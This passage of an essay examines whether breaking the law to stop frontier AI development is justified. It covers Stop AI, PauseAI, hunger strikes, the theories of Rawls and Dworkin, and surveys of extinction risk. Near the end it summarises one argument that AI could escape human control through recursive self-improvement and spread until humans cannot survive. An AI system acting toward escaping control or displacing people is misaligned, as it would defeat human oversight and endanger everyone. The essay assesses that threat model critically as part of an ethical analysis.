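# The ethics of civil disobedience against AI development

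## Civil disobedience and the protests against AI companies

Civil disobedience is a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law by people who want to change a law, policy or practice. Opponents of slavery, racial segregation and nuclear weapons have all used it. Since 2024 a small number of people have used it against frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Many of these protesters believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. Some have blocked or locked company doors, some have occupied an office, and a few have gone on hunger strike. Anyone who has to judge them, such as a juror, a voter or an employee who could not get into the building, must decide whether people who sincerely believe that a company could cause human extinction may break the law to stop it.

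### The fear, the groups and the acts

The protesters fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually all mental tasks. Many expect it to arrive through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design or train better AI systems and progress may speed up beyond human control. The campaign group Stop AI says the point of no return comes when AI can invent new AI better than the best human researcher can, and argues that no experiment could prove such a system safe forever. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence*, written by the organisers of a march in Washington, states that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The companies mostly do not dismiss the danger as imaginary. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that Anthropic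 warned in its paperwork for going public that advanced AI without proper guardrails could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company says RSI is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions expect, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). The companies justify carrying on by arguing that safeguards can contain the risk, that the benefits to medicine and science would be enormous, and that careful developers at the front are better than careless ones. Even experts disagree about how likely the catastrophe is.

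PauseAI and Stop AI share much of this fear but disagree about whether to break the law. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and it has since grown into an international movement with local chapters and a separate American organisation under Holly Elmore, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI wants a halt to dangerous frontier development and protests lawfully. Under its code of conduct, each participant accepts responsibility for complying with all applicable laws. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI and wanted to go further. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 they launched Stop AI, which practises civil disobedience and has blocked office entrances and chained doors shut (Morgan, 2026). Stop AI also demands more than PauseAI does. It wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently and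 to destroy existing general-purpose models at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

Stop AI promises never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does. But in November 2025, Kirchner struck another of the group's leaders in a quarrel and reportedly told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". The group expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared. Reichstadter had left a few months earlier amid internal disputes and has continued to protest.

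The main blockades, occupations and hunger strikes up to early December 2026 are few enough to list:

- October 2024: Stop AI announces a sit-in at OpenAI's gate in San Francisco for the 21st, in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024).
- February 2025: Stop AI members protest at OpenAI's headquarters, and two of them later await trial, Morgan reported.
- Summer 2025: two activists from the climate group Extinction Rebellion spray chalk slogans on the windows of Meta's New York offices, also according to Morgan.
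- September 2025: Reichstadter begins a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic, and Morgan records a second strike, by Michaël Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind in London.
- December 2025: Reichstadter enters the county jail, accused of defying a judge's order to stay off OpenAI's premises, Goldman reported.
- 10 August 2026: thirteen students occupy OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*.
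- 14 August 2026: Wynd Kaufmyn, a Stop AI organiser, surrenders to serve a jail sentence, in the account of Shugerman (2026), in *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI*.
- 19 November 2026: police arrest four people for blocking Anthropic's front doors in San Francisco on the day its shares begin trading, Pho reported.
- 19 November 2026: police in New York arrest at least four people for blocking the door of the Nasdaq building, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*.
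- 23 November 2026: Elliot Callender starts posting daily updates from a hunger strike against RSI outside Anthropic, as Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reported; on 2 December he reaches his tenth day.

Not everyone on this list acted out of fear of extinction. The Nasdaq protesters talked mainly about pension savers' exposure to an AI bubble and about Anthropic's military work. Kaufmyn described her activism to Morgan as anti-establishment and anti-fascist, a fight against corporations that run the world. An argument that justifies breaking the law to prevent extinction does not automatically justify breaking it over financial risks, so a judge has to know what the protest was about.

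### What makes disobedience civil

The most widely accepted definition of civil disobedience comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his book *A Theory of Justice*, defines it as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually with the aim of changing the law or government policies.

A *public* act is done openly and, for Rawls, with fair notice. Stop AI met this stricter standard in October 2024, when it published the date, time and address of its sit-in. Many later theorists don't require notice, because police who know the plan can prevent the protest. Some ask only that protesters take responsibility afterwards, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*.

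The requirement that civil disobedience be *non-violent* rules out acts likely to injure. Rawls added that any interference with other people's civil liberties tends to obscure the civil character of an act. This makes it harder to justify calling a blockade civil, because it works by taking away other people's freedom to enter or leave a building.

*Conscientious* means sincere and serious, even if the protester is mistaken. *Political* means that she appeals to principles of justice her fellow citizens already share, and addresses the majority that holds power. A private moral code or religious doctrine cannot be her only ground. One of the harder questions about the AI protests is whether a disputed technological risk can support such an appeal.

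Rawls also expected civil disobedients to accept the legal consequences, as proof of their sincerity and fidelity to law. Kaufmyn reported to jail to serve 14 days, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). Accepting the consequences need not mean pleading guilty. In 2024 Stop AI's organisers expected arrest and planned to raise the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Some theorists think a civil disobedient should plead guilty and offer no defence. Others, including the philosopher Candice Delmas, think it is enough to submit willingly to arrest and prosecution. On that view, Stop AI's plan was consistent with civil disobedience.

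Two features of the AI protests fit Rawls's account less well. First, he had in mind citizens who accept their constitution as legitimate and nearly just, whereas Stop AI calls the US government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI. In Rawls's scheme, that is a militant's view. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends separating the outward features of an act from the attitudes of the person who does it, and that seems right here. Someone who sits at a door, waits for the police and turns up in court has committed civil disobedience, whatever she thinks of the government. Second, Rawls wrote about protests against government policy, whereas most AI protesters target companies. They also don't object to the trespass laws they break, but this is less of a difficulty because Rawls expressly allowed "indirect" disobedience, in which people break one law to protest about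 something else.

### Neighbouring kinds of protest

Lawful protest can share every feature of civil disobedience except the illegality. In February 2026, PauseAI's British branch marched through London with two allied groups, Pull the Plug and Assemble (PauseAI, 2026). A lawful march can become unlawful while it is under way, since police may declare the assembly unlawful and order the crowd to disperse. Marchers who stay are then breaking the law.

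Conscientious refusal is disobeying a command addressed to oneself because obeying would make one party to a wrong. The usual example is a conscript who refuses to fight. He need not hope to change anyone's mind, and Rawls did not require him to try other means first. No AI case quite fits, because a researcher who objects to the work can resign without breaking any law. KQED reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", and joined the crowd outside the company's headquarters in November.

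Activists often use "direct action" to mean going to the source of a harm instead of asking someone in authority to deal with it. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, lists strikes, sit-ins, blockades and hacktivism as its usual forms. Some of these, such as strikes, may be lawful, while others, such as sit-ins, may be civil disobedience. For ethical purposes, it is more useful to ask how an act is supposed to work. A communicative act gives others reasons or gets their attention, while an obstructive act stops an activity or makes it harder, whether or not anyone is persuaded. One blockade can do both. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, written by an organiser, expresses the hope that the barricades will draw public attention to the companies' recklessness and hinder OpenAI. It also reports the group's much bolder claim that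 a few people could "very easily" stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres.

Uncivil disobedience is principled lawbreaking that lacks one of the marks of civility, for example because it is covert, evasive or destructive. Sabotage and anonymous leaks are standard examples. None of the acts listed above is a clear case. The chalk on Meta's windows comes closest, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts graffiti as uncivil, but chalk washes off. The term leaves open whether such acts are ever justified, and philosophers introduced it so that they could ask that question without first having to pretend that the acts are civil.

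Violence against people is different from civil disobedience. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a firebomb at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that the man faced a state charge of attempted murder. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack. Investigators found a manifesto that warned of human extinction by AI, the same fear that leads protesters to sit in front of AI companies' doors. Sincere fear is therefore not enough to justify everything people do because of it.

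A hunger strike normally breaks no law, so it is not strictly civil disobedience, but it raises similar ethical questions because it also puts pressure on others based on a disputed belief. Callender named eight conditions and promised to stop if any one was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). This combines a plea with a threat of self-harm, and Gandhi thought that some fasts persuade while others coerce.

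### Why breaking the law needs a justification

Most writing on civil disobedience assumes that people in a reasonably just democracy have a moral duty to obey the law, which philosophers call political obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* sets out the usual view that citizens have a moral reason to do what the law requires simply because the law requires it, even if they disagree with the particular rule. Weightier reasons can override this one, and a defender of the sit-ins has to show that they do.

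One ground for the duty to obey the law is fair play. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who benefit from others' cooperation owe something in return. The introductory chapter *Political obligation* gives an everyday version: if we use the roads and hospitals and are protected by the police, we should obey the law in return. Robert Nozick objected that nobody can put me in their debt by giving me benefits I never asked for. George Klosko replied that some goods are so important that merely receiving them creates the duty. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* points out that the real ground may then be a duty to help supply our fellow citizens with essentials, rather than fairness.

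Another objection to civil disobedience is that it fails to respect other people's equal say. Citizens who disagree about AI can vote, lobby and argue, and in principle each counts equally. A protester who shuts down a lawful business because she has not yet won that argument gives her own judgement more weight than her neighbours'. Critics have called this a kind of blackmail. The charge is weaker if the neighbours never really had a say, as many protesters believe about AI.

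Settled rules also have value because they protect all sides. The law against blocking a doorway protects AI companies, abortion clinics, union halls and PauseAI's own meetings alike. If a strong belief in catastrophe were enough to set that law aside, someone convinced that thousands of people die of curable diseases for every month AI is delayed could barricade the regulator.

Some philosophers reject the duty to obey the law. Robert Paul Wolff thought it incompatible with each person's responsibility to govern herself, and A. John Simmons argued that every attempt to establish it has failed. Many recent theorists of civil disobedience start from the same scepticism. Even if the law as such has no moral claim on anyone, an employee who cannot get to her desk at an AI company still has a claim on the protesters in her way, and they owe her a reason. The scepticism does weaken the case against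 breaches that harm or inconvenience nobody, such as staying on an empty private plaza after a guard has said to leave.

### The questions to ask

Someone who has to judge an act of this kind can take the questions in the following order.

1. Is the wrong one that can justify breaking the law? Rawls reserved civil disobedience mainly for clear and serious injustice, and a risk of extinction is an unusual candidate.
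2. How sure must the lawbreaker be? This is the epistemic burden, the duty to have good enough evidence before imposing costs on others for a disputed belief.
3. Have lawful means had a fair trial, or is there good reason to think them useless?
4. Is the harm proportionate to the good that the act can be expected to do, and will the act help at all?
5. Does the act respect democratic decision-making, or bypass it?
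6. Does it persuade people or coerce them?
7. May the target be a private company instead of a government?
8. Do AI researchers share responsibility for the danger, and may protesters target them personally?
9. If the protester stops eating, when does that justifiably press a demand?
10. If the protester damages property, can anything justify it?
11. What happened when earlier protesters acted on a fear of catastrophe, as the opponents of nuclear weapons did?
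12. How do the answers fit together in a real case, such as the locked doors at OpenAI for which Kaufmyn went to jail?

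## Is the wrong one that can justify breaking the law?

Theories of civil disobedience usually restrict it to certain kinds of wrong. Hardly anyone thinks a badly designed tax justifies blocking a doorway, for example. A danger, even an enormous one, is not obviously the right kind of wrong, since an asteroid could kill everyone without treating anyone unjustly. People who break the law to stop AI development therefore need to show either that the danger they fear is also an injustice or that the restriction is a mistake.

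### Rawls's limit

Rawls took civil disobedience to be an appeal to the majority's sense of justice, which can only work if the majority can recognise the injustice once someone points it out. So he would normally reserve it for "substantial and clear injustice", and preferably for injustices that stand in the way of removing others. His examples include laws that stop a minority from voting, owning property or moving from place to place, which people can see are unjust without a study of their effects.

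Rawls treated economic injustices differently. He believed that inequalities of wealth are just only if they benefit the worst-off, but he didn't think people should normally break the law over violations of that principle. Judging whether a tax harms the poor takes economic theory, statistics and, as he put it, "shrewd judgment and plain hunch". Reasonable people disagree, self-interest influences their views, and even an honest protester will struggle to convince others of her good faith. Rawls wanted to leave such disputes to ordinary politics, provided everyone's basic liberties are secure.

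Like nearly everyone else, AI protesters believe that a company may not gamble with other people's lives. But people disagree about whether AI companies are doing that on a serious scale, and the answer depends on forecasts about machines that don't exist yet. Anyone could see racial segregation at a whites-only lunch counter. The danger from AI is harder to establish, as the injustice of a tax often is, so Rawls's account gives the protesters little support.

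However, some of Rawls's reasons for the limit apply badly to AI. He worried about self-interest, but protesters who go to jail make no money from it, while shareholders and employees of AI companies profit if people believe the risk is low. He also assumed that if equal liberty is secure, other injustices "will not get out of hand". A country can correct a bad tax policy after the next election, but nobody could correct the mistake if superintelligence killed everyone. Rawls called his conditions presumptions and expected exceptions, and an irreversible catastrophe is a good candidate for one. His worry about clarity is harder to answer. If most people can't see the injustice, an appeal to their sense of justice will probably fail, even if the protesters are right.

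Other philosophers think the limit is wrong in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objections that it arbitrarily excludes causes such as the treatment of animals, and that movements like abolitionism set out to change what the majority thought was just. Robert Jubb, in contrast, argues in *Disaggregating Political Authority* that Rawls's theory is, if anything, too permissive. But Jubb also opposes classing whole governments as either legitimate or illegitimate, because a government can have a democratic mandate and still fail to protect everyone's basic liberties. This could help the AI protesters, who can accept the government's authority over taxes and traffic while denying its right to let companies endanger everyone.

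### Dworkin's three kinds of conviction

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered a closer precedent. In 1983, protesters in Western Europe were trying to stop the stationing of new American nuclear missiles, and Dworkin presented a paper called "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest" to a conference of German Social Democrats in Bonn. He wanted a way to judge lawbreakers by the kind of conviction they act on, so that people who disagree about nuclear weapons could still agree about the protests. He distinguished three kinds:

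- **Integrity-based** disobedience is refusing to do something that the law requires and one's conscience forbids. An example is a northerner before the American Civil War who would not hand over an escaped slave.
- **Justice-based** disobedience opposes a policy because it violates people's rights, as the civil rights sit-ins did.
- **Policy-based** disobedience opposes a policy because it is dangerously unwise for everyone, including the majority that supports it. Dworkin put the missile protests here.

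Dworkin found policy-based disobedience the hardest to defend. According to *Beyond the Law*, Commentary's review of the book in which the paper appeared, he distinguished individual rights from community goals and thought that rights should win when they conflict. Someone who breaks the law to defend a right can say that the majority never had the authority to violate it, but someone who merely thinks a policy is foolish can't, because majorities are supposed to decide what is good for everyone. She would find it especially hard to justify forcing the majority to give way instead of persuading it. Dworkin concluded that civil disobedience against the missiles was very difficult to justify, whatever one thought about nuclear deterrence. The philosopher Richard Norman rejected that conclusion in a 1986 reply, also called *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, although he sympathised with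 the attempt to sort protests by conviction. Robert Goodin went further and argued that the line between justice and policy is flimsy and arbitrary.

The AI protests aren't integrity-based, because no law requires the protesters to build AI. A protester may feel that she couldn't live with herself if she did nothing, but so do many people who break the law for justice or policy. The Nasdaq protesters' complaint about pension savers and an AI bubble looks policy-based. The complaint about extinction could be justice-based, even though superintelligence would kill the companies' own employees along with everyone else, which makes it seem a terrible mistake with no oppressed group. A risk can violate rights even if the people who create it are also exposed to it. For example, a drunk driver wrongs his passengers although he might die in the same crash.

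### Risking other people's lives without their consent

Philosophers use the term risk imposition for exposing people to a chance of harm without their consent. The argument that AI development is an unjust risk imposition has three steps:

1. By building ever more capable systems, a few companies expose everyone alive to a substantial chance of death.
2. Exposing someone to a substantial chance of death wrongs her, unless she agrees to it or it is part of an arrangement that is fair to her.
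3. Most people have not agreed to this risk, and the arrangement is not fair to them. Nobody could compensate them if the worst happened, and founders and investors stand to gain far more than they do.

It follows that the companies are wronging people now, even if the catastrophe never happens, just as someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs him even if the gun doesn't go off. If this argument succeeds, the protesters can object that the companies have no right to impose this risk on them, not just that AI development is unwise. On Dworkin's scheme, that makes the protest justice-based.

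Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risks gives some support to the first step. Investors who read it could decide not to buy the shares, but other people bear the same risk and have no comparable way to decline it.

One reply is that ordinary life is full of risks that nobody consented to. Around 40,000 people a year die on American roads, roughly one resident in 8,500, and drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission. Such risks can't all be unjust, which is why the second step of the argument allows for fair arrangements. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving comes fairly close. Most people both impose the risk and benefit from it, drivers must have licences and usually insurance, and no crash can kill everyone. AI development meets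 part of the test, since many people find the products useful. But insurance couldn't compensate anyone for human extinction, and the risk may be far larger than that of driving. A 1% chance of dying because of AI would be 85 times an American's yearly risk of dying on the road. If the chance were one in a billion, nobody would have much of a complaint. So whether AI development is unjust depends heavily on the size of the risk, which experts disagree about.

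Defenders of the companies can also reply that the public may gain enormously, for example from new medicines. A large enough benefit can make it fair to put someone at risk, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die. But benefits don't simply replace consent, since she may not operate on a conscious patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably save him. Billions of people can't each have a veto, though, and a woman dying of a disease that AI might cure could reasonably want the companies to hurry. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone, which favours the protesters. Still, if the risk were tiny and the cures nearly certain, stopping would be hard to defend to the dying woman. The prospect of great benefits therefore weakens the protesters' argument without defeating it. It also doesn't show that the companies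 should decide, since they have a stake in the outcome.

A third reply is that governments permit the work, and elected governments can accept risks on behalf of their citizens. This is a good answer when a legislature has examined a danger, set a limit and appointed someone to enforce it, as many have done for nuclear power. It is weaker when a government has merely not forbidden something. The American government also cannot consent on behalf of people in Nigeria or Brazil, who would die too but cannot vote in American elections. And both Rawls and Dworkin denied that a majority may authorise violations of basic rights. Still, someone has to judge how large the risk is, and an elected government has a better claim to do that for its citizens than a protest group.

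Protests against the risk of extinction from AI are therefore best understood as justice-based protests that depend on a disputed fact, the size of the risk. If the risk is substantial, imposing it on everyone is a very serious injustice, and a judge shouldn't dismiss the protests as mere disagreement about policy. But the protesters need good evidence that the risk is substantial before they impose burdens on others.

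Some philosophers would not require an injustice. In *Expert Report*, written for the trials of two climate protesters in British Columbia, Brownlee (2023) argued that civil disobedience can respond to any "morally urgent situation", including a threat to survival. She proposed judging urgency by asking what a person needs something for. Needing water to stay alive is more urgent than needing it to wash the dishes, because a person can go without washing the dishes. Protecting people from extinction counts as urgent on this test, if the threat is real.

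Brownlee also borrowed a test from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah for spotting practices that future generations will condemn. The arguments against such a practice are already well known, its supporters appeal to tradition, human nature or lifestyle instead of giving moral counterarguments, and they avoid learning uncomfortable truths. AI development clearly shows only the first sign. The companies do offer moral arguments, such as that AI could lead to cures and that careful developers should stay in the lead. Some of them also openly warn that their work could be catastrophic, which slaveholders rarely did. This doesn't show that the companies are right, but it makes it harder to say that everyone really knows they are wrong.

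### Claims on behalf of future people

Environmental campaigners often speak for people who have not been born. Read, a philosopher who helped to launch Extinction Rebellion, calls the climate crisis "a huge and urgent injustice" in his essay *Emergency action*, partly because future generations cannot vote or stand up for themselves. He considers the right to disobey in such circumstances basically settled. AI protesters could try to make the same argument.

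The appeal to future generations works best for disasters that people survive. If advanced AI left humanity permanently under the control of machines, or of the few people who owned them, later generations would have to live with a choice they had no say in, much like people born into a ruined climate. But if AI killed everyone, there would be no later generations. It would be strange to say that the companies had wronged people who never existed, because those people would have no lives that could go badly. Many philosophers think that losing the whole human future would be a terrible loss on top of the deaths of everyone alive. However, a loss can be terrible without being an injustice to anyone, and an account like Rawls's requires an injustice. Future people might also benefit greatly from AI, so not all of their interests favour stopping it.

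Protesters can make the point about voting by citing living children rather than the unborn. About a quarter of the people now alive are under 15. They can't vote, have most of their lives ahead of them, and clearly have a right not to be killed.

### Having a right to disobey and being right to disobey

A person can have a right to do something and still be wrong to do it. The Oxford Philosophical Society's *Members’ Day* notes discuss Dworkin's examples of a gambler and a prisoner of war. The gambler has a right to waste his money, so others shouldn't stop him, even though he ought to spend it on something better. The prisoner of war may be right to try to escape, but his guards do nothing wrong when they stop him. Similarly, we can ask whether a protester should have blocked a door, and separately whether the state or anyone else should have let her.

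Rawls held that people have a moral right to civil disobedience only when it is justified. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that this misunderstands rights, because a right to political action has to protect people who use it for bad causes as well. But he denied that people in a liberal state have a general right to civil disobedience, because the law there already protects their right to take part in politics. He accepted that particular acts of disobedience in a liberal state could still be justified. On his view, a Stop AI member there would have to defend a sit-in by showing that it was the right thing to do, rather than by saying that she was exercising a right.

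David Lefkowitz's *On a Moral Right to Civil Disobedience* (2007) argues that citizens of a legitimate liberal democracy must either obey the law or disobey it publicly and within suitable limits. Democracies have to end debates to make decisions, and the losing side might have won with more time or money. Letting that side keep contesting the result through civil disobedience reduces the role of luck. This argument fits AI protesters fairly well, since they are few and the companies are rich. But the right covers persuasion, not coercion, so it would protect a symbolic sit-in more easily than a blockade meant to shut down a company. Lefkowitz also thinks the state may penalise people who use the right, for example with a fine, as long as the penalty doesn't condemn what they did.

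Brownlee bases the right on conscience. She thinks people have a right, within limits, to act on sincere and serious convictions, however democratic their country is, and that this right should protect them from penalties as well as punishment. She thinks protesters show that they are conscientious partly by letting others see what they do and accepting the risks, as some of the AI protesters do. But people can be sincere about very different convictions, and employees who can't get into their offices have rights too. A right based on conscience would be implausible if it let protesters impose whatever burdens they liked on others.

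I find Lefkowitz's limited right the most plausible of these.

A democracy should tolerate some lawbreaking by people whose arguments have had little time to be heard, but not everything that a sincere person might do.

Protesters can't claim a right to break the law that they deny to their opponents. Randle, who went to prison for helping to organise protests against nuclear weapons in Britain, wrote in *Direct Action* (2002) that citizens have the right to decide, for good reasons, to disobey a law. Society still has to debate whether they are right to do so in a particular case. He also insisted that campaigners must grant their opponents the same right, though they can still argue that those opponents are using it badly.

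## How sure must a lawbreaker be about a disputed risk?

Experts disagree about how large the risk from AI is, and a protester who blocks a door imposes a burden on other people based on her own estimate. To justify acting on that estimate, she needs good evidence that the chance of a catastrophe is substantial, but she doesn't have to show that one will happen.

### Real danger, good evidence or sincere belief

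A judge could ask whether the danger is real, whether the evidence supports it, or only whether the protester sincerely believes in it. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly distinguished between judging an act by the facts, by the available evidence and by the agent's beliefs.

Suppose a woman chains shut the gate of a chemical plant because she expects a tank to explode and kill the townspeople. In the first version, the pressure gauge is in the red and the engineer on duty has told her to expect an explosion, but the gauge is broken and the tank is sound. In the second, she has only dreamed of an explosion, but the tank really is about to burst. In the third, she has only dreamed of it and the tank is sound. If only a real danger can justify her act, she is justified only in the second version. If she needs good evidence, she is justified only in the first. If sincere belief is enough,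 she is justified in all three.

Whether a protester should have broken the law should be judged by whether she had good evidence of the danger, because people can't act on facts they don't have. A juror in 2026 doesn't know any more than the defendant does whether superintelligence would kill everyone. If it turns out to be harmless, that won't show that the protesters of 2026 acted wrongly, and a catastrophe wouldn't vindicate someone who had merely guessed. Sincere belief is too weak a standard, because it would allow anyone to close a plant on the basis of a vivid dream. Sincerity does affect blame, however, and a sincere but careless protester deserves less of it than one who exaggerates the danger to get attention.

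A protester's evidence includes what she could have found out with reasonable effort. Vanderheiden (2015) argues that people have a limited obligation to inform themselves and others about their part in harmful social practices, so that they can challenge those practices. A protester has at least as strong a duty to read her critics before she blocks a door. The obligation also applies to employees of AI companies, so failing to look into the danger doesn't excuse them.

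### What experts estimate

Most estimates of the danger come from surveys and forecasting panels, which rarely use the same question. The newest expert forecasts, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, concern a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which is far short of extinction. The experts considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), since updated, gives the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website. Organisers of a 2026 summit on existential risk polled people who were due to attend.

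A 2023 survey is still widely quoted. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), it asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% after slow progress, 10% after rapid progress (medians) | Not given in the summary |
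| Metaculus forecasters, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5% (mean), about 3 points of it from AI | Average only |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% (median) | Middle half 14–50%, full range 5–95% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% (median) | Mean of 16.2%, because some answers were very high |

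The answers depend heavily on who gives them. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to attend a summit on preventing one. At a public event at Harvard, the typical audience member chose 40–60% in answer to nearly the same question that researchers had answered in 2023. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone an expert on its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. It also identified two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an agent nobody could control. Nearly everyone who took part in the 2023 survey was asked an extinction question, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, contrary to some critics' suspicion that only a handful of researchers answered one.

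Estimates of a risk also depend on how the question is worded. In research published in 2023, people who had to state the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the answer had to take the form "1 in X", the median was about 750,000 times lower. The word "catastrophe" can also cover events much milder than extinction. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But the study counts a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, according to its summary, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, so a protester who cited it as evidence of extinction would be misusing it.

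Discussion has not settled the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, the sceptical forecasters put it at 0.12%, and neither side moved far. In an earlier tournament of 169 forecasters, which Hadshar helped to describe, estimates of extinction from AI mostly ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Individual experts are even further apart, with *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) listing the computer scientist Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can control advanced AI, at 99.9%.

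AI models' answers vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the 2023 question. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. However, the models were trained on much of the same human writing, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

A protester can truthfully say that many informed people put the risk at several per cent or more, but not that experts in general expect extinction. She also shouldn't simply adopt the estimate she likes best. Unless she can explain why the sceptics are wrong, she should give their view some weight. A simple average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which gives very low estimates more influence, is about 1.5%. These results differ more than sixfold, but neither is negligible.

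### What the companies admit

AI companies have supplied some of the protesters' best evidence. In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic warned of existential risks and acknowledged that this concern exists even "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company also admitted that AI models' abilities may advance faster than it can develop safety measures for them.

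Company leaders have been blunter outside such filings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. That could include catastrophes that don't kill everyone, though people often cite the figure as his estimate of extinction.

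Coxon's resignation in September 2026 prompted more estimates from people inside the field. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next decade at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). He thought the risk from current models was low and feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number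 but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

These admissions make the protester's case easier to defend because the people who made them know the technology well and usually have a financial interest in playing down the danger. A company that warns investors that advanced AI might end humanity also can't consistently tell a jury that no reasonable person could believe it.

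But the admissions have limits as evidence. As Mills points out, every company that goes public has to set out its risks, and a warning that something could happen doesn't establish how likely it is. Talk of world-ending power may also make a product sound impressive. People who admit the danger often deny that their own company should stop, because they believe less careful competitors would carry on, so admitting a 10% risk doesn't commit them to the protester's remedy. The admissions also came from the companies and their senior staff. The protester still owes independent evidence to people who have admitted nothing, such as a receptionist who can't get into the building or someone who works for another firm on the same floor.

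### The claim of near-certain extinction

Stop AI has claimed a far higher risk than the surveys or the companies support. In October 2024 it announced that the chance of human-level AI causing extinction was above 99%, and Remmelt Ellen, one of its organisers, defended the figure in his essay on the barricades. He argued that nobody can prove in advance, by experiment or mathematics, that such a system will stay safe. Complex machinery eventually fails in ways its engineers didn't foresee, and he thinks there are fundamental limits to how well anyone could control it. AI hardware can withstand temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. Ellen expects the components that are best at getting themselves copied to spread over time, much as in evolution, and to change the environment to suit their needs until humans can't survive in it.

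The first part of this argument supports caution but not a particular estimate of the risk, because failing to prove that something is safe doesn't prove that it is deadly. The evolutionary part could support a high estimate, but it assumes that neither people nor well-designed AI systems could keep control of which machines get built. Ellen thinks such control is impossible, but many researchers disagree.

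The figure also isn't tied to a date. If the risk of extinction were a constant 1% a year, the cumulative risk would pass 99% after about 460 years but would be just under 10% over the first decade. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year as people learned to control the technology, the cumulative risk would never reach 2%. So even if Ellen is right that extinction is nearly certain eventually, it doesn't follow that blocking a door this year is urgent.

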